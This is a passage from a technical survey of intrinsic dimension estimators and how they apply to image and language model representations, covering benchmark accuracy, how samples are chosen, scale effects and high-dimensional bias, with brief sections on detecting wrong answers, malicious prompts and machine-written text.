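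The method needs many close pairs, which become rare in high dimensions. Granata and Carnevale cite a requirement of about 100,000 points for 10 dimensions and 10 billion for 20. Binnie and colleagues object that such limits assume the number of neighbours keeps growing like $r^d$ up to the full width of the dataset, which is often false. In practice, too few points usually make the estimate too low.

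### Distances along the manifold

Two points on adjacent turns of a scroll are close in a straight line but far apart along the paper. The distance along the paper is the geodesic distance. Granata and Carnevale approximate it by linking each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and finding the shortest path between every pair of points through these links.

They then compare the distribution of these path lengths with the distribution on a $D$-dimensional sphere. On a sphere of radius 1, the points at distance $r$ from a pole form a smaller sphere of radius $\sin r$ and dimension $D-1$, so the density of distances is

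$$p(r) \propto \sin^{D-1} r$$

The peak becomes narrower as $D$ increases. Granata and Carnevale rescale the measured distances so that the two peaks coincide, then choose the $D$ that best fits the part just below the peak. They report that 1,000 points, or even 100, can be enough to recognise a ten-dimensional set, because many pairs lie near the peak.

On the 698 computer-generated faces, this method gave 2.8, close to 3, the number of quantities that varied. Levina and Bickel got 4.3 on the same faces, and TwoNN gave 3.5. On 1,032 handwritten 2s, this method gave 4.8, compared with 12 to 14 from earlier methods. Granata and Carnevale conclude that the earlier figures were probably too high, but nobody knows the true dimension of handwritten 2s. Using paths through a graph filters out small-scale noise, but it may also filter out small, real variations in handwriting.

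The choice of $k$ also matters here. Too many links create shortcuts between turns of the scroll, which raise the estimate, and too few leave the graph in separate pieces. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to the layers of two image classifiers with $k=20$. They measured each category of image separately and also computed an estimate from nearest-neighbour distances.

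### Minimum spanning trees and persistent homology

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of straight links that joins all the points of a sample. If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional region, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. The tree has $n-1$ links, so its total length grows like

$$L(n) \propto n \cdot n^{-1/d} = n^{(d-1)/d}$$

Quadrupling the number of points on a sheet doubles the length of the tree, but adding points on a wire hardly lengthens it, because the tree already runs from one end of the wire to the other.

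To estimate the dimension, one draws subsamples of increasing size, computes the length of each tree, and fits a line to $\log L$ against $\log n$. If the line has slope $m$, the estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

A more general version raises each link length to a power $\alpha$ before adding them up, and the estimate becomes $\alpha/(1-m)$.

Many papers call the result the persistent-homology dimension. Persistent homology studies how the shape of a point cloud changes as one links points at increasing distances. Its simplest form, degree 0, tracks how points merge into clusters. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) states that the distances at which clusters merge are exactly the link lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so both give the same dimension. Birdal and colleagues used this dimension to study the path of a network's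 weights during training, but it applies equally to a layer's representations.

This estimator does not need locally constant density. Uneven density changes the length of the tree but, in a large enough sample, not how fast it grows as points are added. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) illustrates the difference with up to 200 points spaced evenly along a helix. The tree gives a dimension of 1, while the TwoNN estimate grows without limit as points are added. Away from the ends, each point has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

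Mordacq and colleagues use the tree on image models trained without labels, partly because such training makes the representations depend on one another. This concern applies mainly to the training images. Once the weights are fixed, new images drawn independently have independent representations, which need not form an even pattern like the one on the helix.

In high dimensions the slope is close to 1, and small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The correct slope for 20 dimensions is 0.95, but a measured slope of 0.96 gives an estimate of 25, and 0.94 gives 16.7. Computing time is another drawback, since the classic algorithms take time at least proportional to the square of the number of points, according to *T-REGS* (2025). Binnie and colleagues suggest building the tree from a nearest-neighbour graph to save time.

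Some newer estimators obtain the dimension from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from data. Das and colleagues name one of these, FLIPD, as a candidate for future tests because it does not search for neighbours.

### Linear measures of spread

The linear measures use the eigenvalues of the whole set of representations instead of those of small neighbourhoods. The simplest is the linear dimension, the smallest number of principal components that together explain 90% of the variance:

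$$m_{90} = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \ge 0.9 \sum_i \lambda_i\Big\}$$

The participation ratio avoids a cutoff:

$$PR = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Spectral entropy treats each eigenvalue's share of the variance, $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$, as a probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, can be read as a number of directions. If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both $PR$ and $e^H$ equal $m$. Some authors compute the entropy from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This makes the shares more even, so the result is generally larger.

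A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, but these measures all give 2. Suppose the points are $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with $\theta$ uniformly distributed. Each coordinate has variance 1/2 and the two are uncorrelated, so both eigenvalues are 1/2. One component explains only half the variance, so the linear dimension is 2. The participation ratio is $1^2/(1/4+1/4) = 2$. The entropy is $\ln 2$, and its exponential is 2.

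The intrinsic dimension is 1, because the angle alone locates a point. The pointwise definition also gives 1, because the probability that another random point lies within a straight-line distance $r$ is $(2/\pi)\arcsin(r/2)$, which is close to $r/\pi$ for small $r$ and so grows with an exponent of 1.

The gap becomes much larger if we add the coordinates $\cos 2\theta$, $\sin 2\theta$ and so on up to $\cos 50\theta$, $\sin 50\theta$. The points still form a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but they vary equally in 100 directions. The linear dimension is 90, and the other two measures are 100.

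Linear measures can also underestimate intrinsic dimension, although Recanatesi and colleagues report that PCA greatly overestimated it for their image data. For example, a solid block with variances of 100, 1 and 1 along its three axes has an intrinsic dimension of 3. Its first component explains 98% of the variance, so its linear dimension is 1, and its participation ratio is 1.04.

### Accuracy on manifolds of known dimension

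Binnie and colleagues tested 13 estimators on 24 synthetic manifolds with dimensions from 1 to 70, placed in spaces of up to 96 dimensions. For each manifold they drew 20 random samples at each of four sizes, from 625 to 5,000 points. They compared the best setting for each manifold, which they could find only because they knew its true dimension, with one setting that did well across all the manifolds.

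Local PCA's estimates often differed widely between the best and common settings. With 5,000 points from the curved 12-dimensional manifold, the best setting gave 12.0 and the common setting gave 23.0. On a similar 6-dimensional manifold, the estimates were 6.0 and 11.0. Binnie and colleagues describe such overfitting as frequent and warn that many estimators may not generalise beyond the datasets used to test them. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because nobody knows a layer's true dimension and can tune the settings to match it. TwoNN, GRIDE and the spanning tree have few settings and usually lost little accuracy with a common one.

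Most estimators were accurate up to about six dimensions but underestimated higher ones, partly because of boundaries. In a 20-dimensional ball, 88% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, so most points are near the surface and lack neighbours on one side. Two methods that use angles did well on flat sets of high dimension. Expected simplex skewness (ESS) measures how close to perpendicular the directions to neighbouring points are, since random directions become closer to perpendicular as the dimension rises. DANCo compares both angles and distances with those in samples from spheres of known dimension.

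No estimator did well on curved manifolds above six dimensions. Overestimates were common on sets of rotation matrices, which are curved and have no boundary, so a correction that raises every estimate could make some of them worse.

To study curvature, Binnie and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from the surface of a ring in three-dimensional space. As the neighbourhoods grew, local PCA began to estimate three dimensions instead of two, starting on the inner side of the ring. The Levina-Bickel estimator made fewer such errors with larger neighbourhoods. They attribute this to the fact that local PCA fits a flat surface, while the Levina-Bickel estimator uses only distances from one point, which bending changes less.

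Binnie and colleagues found that Gaussian noise affected every estimator they tested. On some datasets, a standard deviation of only 0.01 substantially changed the local PCA estimate. Correlation dimension resisted noise best, and most methods coped well with a few outliers. However, the estimators' settings were chosen on noise-free data, which put methods with an adjustable scale, such as GRIDE, at a disadvantage. Mordacq and colleagues describe the spanning-tree estimator as robust to noise, but Binnie and colleagues found that noise tended to make its estimates too high.

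In HomID, Das and colleagues tested six estimators on five families of manifolds that look the same from every point but bend by different amounts in different directions. One example is the set of all planes through the origin of a higher-dimensional space. The estimators included ABID, which relies on the fact that the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$.

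| Estimator | Average size of error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 11.5% | −7.9% |
| Local PCA (largest gap) | 12.1% | +4.7% |
| Levina-Bickel, with a noise correction | 19.1% | −14.9% |
| ABID | 20.8% | −16.6% |
| Correlation dimension | 75.4% | −75.4% |
| DANCo | 121.5% | +109.9% |

DANCo and correlation dimension had the two worst results. DANCo's error was 547% on one family but only 13% to 19% on the other four. Correlation dimension normally uses all pairs of points at once, but Das and colleagues applied each estimator around every point and averaged the results. Correlation dimension's error may therefore reflect this procedure more than the method itself, especially as Binnie and colleagues found it accurate on rotation matrices.

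The estimators almost always did worse on these manifolds than on spheres of the same dimension in the same surrounding space, except for one way of representing the planes. Das and colleagues suggest uneven bending as the cause, but accept that they have not fully identified it. Stretching a sphere unevenly raised the errors sharply, but stretching the HomID manifolds further had little effect. Density and average curvature showed no clear relationship with the errors.

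### Choosing an estimator

TwoNN and GRIDE are reasonable defaults for comparing layers, with the same settings and number of points for each. Both need little tuning, and TwoNN had the smallest average error in HomID. GRIDE is preferable when noise dominates the shortest distances. Above about six dimensions, differences between layers are more reliable than the estimates themselves if the errors are similar in each layer.

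ESS is a good second estimator, and Binnie and colleagues recommend it as a standard comparison. Because it uses angles, its agreement with TwoNN is stronger evidence than agreement between two distance-based methods. Local PCA is the natural choice when a study needs the directions along the manifold as well as their number, but the study must use more neighbours than the expected dimension and report the threshold clearly. A correlation plot is useful for showing how the dimension changes with distance.

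The geodesic method suits folded data with too few points for reliable short distances, as long as the graph is connected and free of shortcuts. A spanning tree is worth trying when density varies sharply and the dimension is low enough for the slope to be informative. Linear measures help determine how many directions a linear compression should keep.

Binnie and colleagues advise running several estimators with various settings, since none worked well in every case. If the results disagree, the range of estimates is more informative than the single estimate that looks most plausible.

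## Choosing which activations form the sample

A layer produces a vector for every image, or for every token of every text, and the researcher chooses which of these vectors to give the estimator. This choice can change the result several-fold. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, give typical values of around 40 for the last tokens of many texts and around 10 for all the tokens of one text. Both values can be right because they describe different sets of points.

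| Points in the sample | What differs between points | What a high estimate would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per image, whole dataset | Subject, pose, lighting, background | The layer keeps many independent differences between images |
| One vector per image, one category | Everything except the category | The layer keeps much of the variation within the category |
| Last token of many texts | What the model has gathered from each text to predict the next token | Texts differ in many independent ways that the model has registered |
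| Average over the tokens of each text | Topic, style and vocabulary | The overall make-up of the texts varies in many ways |
| All tokens of one text | Words and their contexts | The text contains many unrelated kinds of word and context |
| Successive states during one answer | The point the answer has reached | The answer passes through widely varied states |

A low estimate may mean either that the inputs differ in few ways or that the layer has discarded most of their differences. Comparing layers on the same inputs helps separate these explanations because the inputs stay fixed, but comparing two sets of inputs at one layer does not.

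### One vector per image

In the last layers of a classifier, images of one category tend to lie close together and far from the rest. An estimator that uses only the nearest few neighbours therefore measures variation within categories, even if the sample covers the whole dataset. But in a sample of 10,000 images spread evenly over 1,000 categories, each image has only nine others in its category. Its sixteen nearest neighbours must include images from other categories, so a GRIDE estimate that uses the sixteenth neighbour mixes variation within and between categories.

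Restricting the sample to one category avoids the effect of mixing categories on the estimate. If the sample's dimension falls from one layer to the next, the network has probably discarded differences that don't affect the label, such as pose and background. Schulte and Rügamer measured single categories of ImageNet photographs in ResNet-34, a 34-layer classifier. The estimates still rose over the early layers, so mixing categories cannot be the only reason estimates rise there for whole datasets.

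### One vector per text

If the sample consists of each text's last token, the estimate can depend on where the texts end. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token itself (and, in some models, its position). Information from the rest of the text enters only as the layers combine tokens. If every text ends in a full stop, all the points may coincide before the first layer, which leaves the ratio of neighbour distances undefined. If the texts break off at arbitrary places, the early layers mostly reflect which word came last.

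Averaging activations over all tokens, as Valeriani and colleagues do for protein and image transformers, reduces the influence of the final token. Differences specific to single tokens largely cancel, leaving what the tokens of a text have in common. Before the first layer, the average also ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same point. Token-specific variation cancels less in short texts than in long ones, so mixing lengths in a sample adds variation unrelated to content. The intrinsic dimension can peak at different layers for averages and last tokens, which may explain part of a disagreement about where models form abstractions.

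### True and false answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, used last tokens to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Each answer contributed one point to the sample, the representation of its last token at a middle layer, and its earlier tokens were left out. The researchers then used a version of the Levina-Bickel estimator to estimate the local dimension around each answer from its 500 nearest neighbours among the other answers.

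Wrong answers had higher dimensions than correct ones. In samples of 1,000 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, TwoNN gave 10.1 for correct answers and 15.5 for wrong ones. The gap was smaller on CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, with 16.2 for correct answers and 17.8 for wrong ones. Averaged over the four datasets, a random wrong answer had a higher dimension than a random correct one about 75% of the time for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. The best competing method, which samples ten answers per question and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 69% and 74%.

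Yin and colleagues suggest that wrong answers need more dimensions because they mix the human language of the prompt with the model's own. Wrong answers may instead just be unusual. Detection of wrong answers improved as the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole dataset, where the estimate is no longer local. If an answer is at distance 10 from the centre of a group of answers with radius 1, all its neighbours are between 9 and 11 away. Because these distances are so similar, the Levina-Bickel formula returns about 10 or more, even if the group lies along a straight line. A high estimate can therefore mark an outlier, whatever the dimension of the other answers.

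### All the tokens of one text

Viswanathan and colleagues took 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and cut each to 1,024 tokens. They ran the texts through four language models with 32 layers of 4,096 units and estimated a dimension for each text at every layer. Their main results use GRIDE with distances to the second and fourth neighbours. The estimates peaked in the early to middle layers.

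They then cut texts into blocks and shuffled the blocks, starting with four blocks of 256 tokens and ending with 1,024 single tokens. Smaller blocks gave a higher peak, and full shuffling raised the average over all 2,244 texts. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, they replaced some words with random ones and left the rest in order. Replacing 10% of the words was enough to raise the dimension, and the increase levelled off once around 40% to 60% were replaced.

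Shuffling instead lowers the estimate when the sample consists of the last tokens of many texts. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the low dimension within an intact text to shared meaning, but the low dimension of last tokens after shuffling to a lack of shared meaning, and these explanations are hard to reconcile. A more likely reason is that the last token's activation can carry information from the whole of a coherent text, and coherent texts differ in many ways. In a shuffled text, it may carry little information beyond the last few words.

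The dimension of a text also rose with the model's prediction loss, the negative log probability the model gave to each actual token, averaged over the text. In OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation between loss and dimension, as estimated by TwoNN, was 0.69. Earlier work that compared whole datasets of last tokens found a correlation of only 0.13 for the same model and estimator, which is indistinguishable from zero.

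Viswanathan and colleagues trace the link to the final step of the model, which turns the last layer's representations into probabilities for the next token. In a toy case, suppose the predictions are spread evenly over all possible probability distributions on $D$ tokens, a set with $D-1$ dimensions. Their expected entropy, or average uncertainty, is

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_{k=2}^{D} \frac{1}{k} \approx \ln D - 0.42$$

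so it grows with the logarithm of $D$. Real predictions are not spread so evenly, but the example makes a link plausible.

In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) argue that dimension and uncertainty are separate properties. Multiplying all the final representations by a constant leaves their dimension unchanged, but it can turn nearly uniform predictions into nearly certain ones. In a collection of 172,750 human and machine-written texts, they found only a weak correlation between a text's spanning-tree dimension and its loss per token. Viswanathan and colleagues found a stronger correlation, which text length cannot explain because all their texts had the same length. The results may differ because of the estimator, or because Pedashenko and colleagues removed texts with estimates outside the range 2 to 18.

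Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise malicious prompts from the prompts' estimated dimensions across the layers. On three datasets of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 90% to 94%, compared with 53% to 80% for Llama Guard, a model trained to screen prompts. In one of these datasets, however, the harmless texts came from the Pile and the attacks from elsewhere, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the source.

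### Human and machine-written text

In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) proposed using the intrinsic dimension of a single text to test whether a machine wrote it. They ran texts of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, regardless of which model had written them, and estimated the dimension of each text's token representations with a spanning tree. The estimate is unstable with so few points, so they averaged it over repeated subsamples.

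Human-written Wikipedia articles had an average dimension of 9.5, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Texts from GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3.5 averaged about 8. The two groups overlapped considerably. A threshold that misclassified 1% of human texts detected 40% of the GPT-3.5 texts and 25% of the GPT-2 texts. When models were set to choose words more randomly, their text had a higher average dimension than human text.

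The gap has not held reliably for later models. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) reports that text from GPT-4o had a higher dimension than human text, while text from an older GPT-3.5 model had a lower one. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, tested the detector in 16 settings that differed in subject, language, generator and writing task. Its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and was 0.48 for GPT-4. Quaremba and colleagues still measured lower TwoNN estimates for machine text in the layers of Llama-3-8B, but an average difference may be too small to classify individual texts.

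Genre can affect a text's intrinsic dimension more than whether a human or a machine wrote it. Pedashenko and colleagues found average dimensions of 7.5 to 8 for scientific writing and up to 10.5 for fiction, while Tulchinskii and colleagues found a difference of only about 1.5 between human and machine text. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore tend to flag human-written scientific abstracts as machine-generated. The average dimension also rose with reading level in a collection of 189 texts, each in three versions, from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones.

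Tulchinskii and colleagues reported similar intrinsic dimensions across genres, from 9.2 to 9.6, but they compared only Wikipedia, fiction and answers to questions. They found fiction slightly below Wikipedia, whereas Pedashenko and colleagues found it clearly above. The choice of model is unlikely to explain this difference, since Pedashenko and colleagues got nearly the same order of genres with RoBERTa as with two other models.

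### Successive states during an answer

As a language model writes an answer, a researcher can record the representation at the last position after each new token. In a left-to-right model, later tokens do not change the representations of earlier ones, so this sample is almost the same as the representations of all the tokens in the finished answer, excluding the prompt. It differs from the samples of Viswanathan and colleagues mainly because the model wrote the text itself.

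Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, recorded answers of up to 15,000 tokens from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They used the tight local estimator (TLE), which uses the distances from a point to its 20 nearest neighbours and the distances among those neighbours. The estimated dimension fell quickly with depth and often settled below 10.

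Lower intrinsic dimension was not reliably associated with better performance on reasoning tests. Ma and colleagues therefore combined the dimension with a measure of the states' spread and with the dimension of the model's vocabulary vectors. The combined score had a rank correlation above 0.9 with results on every benchmark they examined. However, the spread measure also grows with layer width, activation size and answer length, so the score may partly reflect the size of the model.

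Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, collected states from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They estimated the dimension of these states with the corrected Levina-Bickel formula and found that it dipped in the middle layers. They also gave the model short sequences with patterns such as ABBA, for example "cat dog dog cat". In roughly the same layers, a probe trained to recognise the patterns in one set of words worked best on a different set, while the identity of the words became harder to recover. They conclude that the middle layers turn words into general rules. But the evidence for rules comes from the short sequences, and doesn't show that the same change lowered the dimension of the mathematics answers.

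These profiles differ from one another and from the early-to-middle peak that Viswanathan and colleagues found for the tokens of a text. The studies used different models, texts and estimators, and only a comparison that varied one at a time could show which matters.

### Why successive states are not independent samples

Both the nearest-neighbour estimators and the theorem that Tulchinskii and colleagues cite for the growth of the spanning tree assume that the points are independent. The last tokens of separately drawn texts come close to meeting this condition, but tokens from the same text violate it because each representation depends on the tokens before it.

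A random walk shows how large the error can be. Suppose a state moves one unit at each step, in a new random direction, through a space with thousands of dimensions. The steps are nearly perpendicular, so two states $m$ steps apart are about $\sqrt{m}$ units apart. Within a distance $r$ of any state there are about $2r^2$ others, half earlier and half later. This count grows as $r^2$, and the Levina-Bickel formula with 20 neighbours estimates the dimension at about 2.4, although the walk can move in thousands of directions. TwoNN errs in the other direction and gives an enormous estimate, as on the evenly spaced helix, because each state's two nearest neighbours, one step before and one step after, are almost equally far away.

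A language model's states can change sharply from one word to the next, and the nearest neighbour of a comma may be another comma hundreds of tokens away. The real error may therefore be much smaller than in the random walk. Researchers could check this by counting how many of each state's nearest neighbours are also close to it in the text. Viswanathan and colleagues checked that the density around tokens was roughly constant out to about 20 neighbours, but this does not test independence. Dependence between nearby tokens could also affect their shuffling experiment, because shuffling changes the strength of that dependence as well as destroying the meaning.

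As a control, Ma and colleagues shuffled the order of the tokens within each recorded trajectory and estimated the dimension again. Based on their description, this control cannot detect dependence, because the estimator uses only the positions of the points and gives the same result whatever their order.

Dependence also makes the usual error bars too narrow, because neighbouring tokens partly repeat each other's information.

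In research on chaotic time series, a common remedy is to leave out neighbours that are close in time. Zhang and colleagues search for neighbours among all the other states, and Ma and colleagues describe no such exclusion. Another option is to take one state from each of many separate answers, for example at the hundredth token. This makes the points nearly independent, but it measures how answers differ from one another at that stage, not how a single answer develops.

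## Choosing the scale and checking the estimate for error

Once a researcher has chosen which activations to measure, the estimate still depends on the size of the neighborhood used around each point, the number of points, and how the points cluster. Each of these can move the estimate well outside its error bars.

### Noise at small scales and folding at large ones

Facco and colleagues showed the effect of scale using 50,000 points on a flat plane, with slight noise added in 20 independent directions. They split the points into random subsets of equal size, ran TwoNN on each subset and averaged the results, a procedure called thinning or decimation. With about 1,000 points per subset, the estimate levelled off at 2. In larger subsets, where neighbours are closer together, noise raised the estimate. In very small subsets it fell towards 1, since two points always lie on a line.

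A range of scales over which the estimate hardly changes is called a plateau. Facco and colleagues take the value there as the number of directions in which the data vary substantially. In their example, a flexible molecule, each atom has three coordinates, but the atoms block one another, so most combinations of coordinates can barely change. An unlimited sample would reveal all these tiny movements, so the estimated dimension would be correct but of little use.

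The distances between neighbours have to be much larger than the noise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* tested this with 20,000 points along a noisy spiral in a plane. The estimate was 2 when the average distance to the neighbours was below the standard deviation of the noise, and reached 1 only when that distance was about ten times the standard deviation.

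With fixed weights, a neural network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, apart from rounding. The small-scale "noise" in a layer therefore comes from small differences between inputs, such as the grain of a photograph or the choice of a synonym. Choosing the plateau excludes these differences from the dimension estimate.

At large scales, the shape of the manifold causes errors in the estimate. On a scroll, a large neighbourhood includes points from the next turn, and in a sparse sample this happens after only a few neighbours. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) attributes an error on a helix of 2,500 points to the eighth neighbour lying on a different part of the curve. On the computer-generated faces, the TwoNN estimate rose from 3.5 to about 4 at larger scales.

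*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) reports a more extreme case in networks that turn a location on Earth into a vector. Latitude and longitude determine each vector, so if the vectors change smoothly with location, they form a set of at most two dimensions. For one of these networks, GeoCLIP, the angle-based estimator ESS gave a dimension of about 12 with 5 neighbours and nearly 99 with 200. A heavily folded surface could produce such estimates, because even the nearest sampled points may lie on different folds.

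### Finding a plateau

Users of GRIDE usually compare the first and second neighbours, then the second and fourth, the fourth and eighth, and so on, and plot the estimates. On a noisy two-dimensional Gaussian, Denti and colleagues found that these estimates settled near 2 at shorter distances than those of thinned TwoNN. GRIDE also takes about half as long for wide layers, because thinning requires calculating distances again for each subset size.

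*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* compares methods at the same scale by dividing the number of points by the average rank of the neighbours used. On 6,742 images of handwritten 1s, TwoNN, GRIDE and the Levina-Bickel estimator gave similar results when this quotient was about 700, even though they used between 1,685 and 6,742 images. Across all quotients, the estimates ranged from 8 to 13. Two studies of the same data could therefore report 8 and 13 only because they used different scales.

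Cheng and colleagues chose the scale for language models by plotting GRIDE estimates for several layers against $k$, the rank of the nearer neighbour, using the last tokens of 10,000 passages, each 20 tokens long. For each model and collection of texts, they picked a value of $k$ on the plateau by eye and used it for every layer. It was usually around 32, so GRIDE compared the distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours. Halving or doubling $k$ barely changed how the estimates varied across layers.

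Comparisons between conditions are less reliable, because Cheng and colleagues chose $k$ separately for each. For Llama on Wikipedia text, they used 64 for intact passages and 16 for shuffled ones, and for OLMo on novels, they used 32 and 8. For Pythia, they used 4 early in training on two of the three text collections, and 32 or 64 later. These differences are larger than the factor of two they tested. Shuffling may well lower the dimension, as they conclude, but plotting both conditions at several shared values of $k$ would show whether scale is part of the cause.

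*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* chooses the scale by a rule rather than by eye, using the range of distances within which the density is constant. Calculating the density requires the dimension, so the method has to find values of the two that agree.

For some data, the estimates have no clear plateau. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, they fell as the neighbourhoods grew, most in the layers with the highest dimension. The whole curve is then more informative than any single value.

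### Underestimation in high dimensions

Nearest-neighbour estimators assume that neighbours are close by. In high dimensions, no practical sample meets this assumption. Suppose $N$ points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The share of them within a distance $r$ of the centre is $r^d$, so we can expect to find one point there when $N r^d = 1$. The nearest point to the centre is therefore at a distance of about

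$$r \approx N^{-1/d}$$

| Dimension | Distance from the centre to the nearest of 10,000 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.91 |

In a 100-dimensional ball, the point nearest the center is most of the way to the edge. Reducing that distance to 0.40 of the radius would take about $10^{40}$ points.

Distance alone does no harm at the centre, because the density there is constant all the way to the edge. The harm comes from the many points near the surface, which lack neighbours on one side. For a point on the surface, the number of others within a distance $r$ grows roughly like $\left(r\sqrt{1-r^2/4}\right)^d$ instead of $r^d$. The exponent that an estimator finds at that distance is then about

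$$d\;\frac{1-r^2/2}{1-r^2/4}$$

For points spread evenly over the surface of a unit sphere, a dimension estimate based on neighbours at distance $r$ is close to the true dimension $d$ when $r$ is small, but only about two thirds of $d$ when $r = 1$. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is about 1.1 away, and the estimate is between 55 and 60.

Simulations show the same pattern. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* applied GRIDE to 32,000 points in cubes of various dimensions. In two dimensions the estimate was 1.97. In 50 dimensions it was 34 using the first and second neighbours and 30 using the 16th and 32nd. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of increasing dimension, with 20 samples for each. Both the TwoNN and Levina-Bickel estimates fell further below the true dimension as it rose, and changing the number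 of neighbours did not fix this. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger space made little difference, so layer width is not the cause. These later results suggest that TwoNN underestimates, whereas Facco and colleagues had written that sharp boundaries make it overestimate.

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* gives the rule of thumb that TwoNN estimates are very close to the true dimension below about 20, and that higher estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound is enough for some arguments. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses TwoNN to argue that the set of images a network assigns to a concept has a far higher dimension than natural images of that concept. Underestimating the higher dimension only strengthens this argument. But lower bounds cannot show that one layer has a lower dimension than another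 unless the bias is similar in both. Schulte and Rügamer use a mathematical argument about depth to deny that the bias is consistent across layers.

An estimate of intrinsic dimension may not even be a lower bound, because noise and folding push estimates up. It is safe to call it one only where a scale analysis shows no sign of either.

Noise and high-dimensional bias are easy to confuse because both make the estimate rise as the sample grows. A larger sample has closer neighbours, which reveal the noise and reduce the bias. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* compared the last hidden layer of an image classifier with artificial Gaussian data that had the same correlations. The estimate for the layer was low and stable, but the estimate for the Gaussian data was much higher and grew with the sample. The paper takes this growth as a sign that the estimate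 is ill-defined. More likely, the sample was too small to show the dimension, since a Gaussian distribution has a definite one, equal to the number of directions in which it varies. A useful control is to run the same scale analysis on artificial points of known dimension, with the same sample size. If they give a similar curve, bias alone could explain the original one.

Newer estimators reduce the bias but don't remove it. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* reports much lower bias than competing methods, but still finds significant errors for small samples in high dimensions.

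### What error bars leave out

Because GRIDE's confidence intervals cover only sampling error, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* recommends plotting the observed distance ratios against the distribution that the model predicts. For evenly spread two-dimensional data, GRIDE at $k=256$ gave an estimate of 1.930 ± 0.001, and the observed and predicted distributions differed visibly among the largest ratios. A clear mismatch is enough to reject an estimate, though the estimate can still be wrong when the distributions match well.

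Some studies get error bars by repeating the estimate on random subsamples. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* drew 90% of the points each time. These subsamples share most of their points, so the spread between them understates how much a new set of images would change the result. Separate samples avoid this problem, but they all have the same bias if they are the same size.

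### Matching the composition of the samples

Two samples of equal size can differ in how their points cluster. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 Wikipedia passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions, using GRIDE to estimate the dimension of the last-token representations in the language model Qwen3-8B. Nouns had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the passages ended in more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. When Osman and colleagues instead used 25 words from each class, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

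To find out why, they built eleven sets of 10,000 passages. In the first, every passage ended in the same noun. The next had 25 nouns with 400 passages each, and so on up to 10,000 nouns with one passage each. Every passage had three complete sentences and a fourth that broke off at the noun, so passages ending in the same noun still had different contexts. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, at six scales from $k=16$ to $k=512$. At scale $k$, GRIDE compares a point's distances to its $k/2$-th and $k$-th nearest neighbours.

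Their explanation rests on earlier evidence that a word's representations in different contexts are more similar to one another than to those of other words. If $N$ passages contain $n$ nouns equally often, each noun has $m = N/n$ passages, and each point has $m-1$ others with the same noun. When $k$ is less than $m$, both neighbours can share the point's noun, and the estimate describes how context changes the representation of a single word. When $k/2$ is at least $m$, both neighbours must come from other nouns, and the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged. The switch begins when $m = k$, that is, at

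$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

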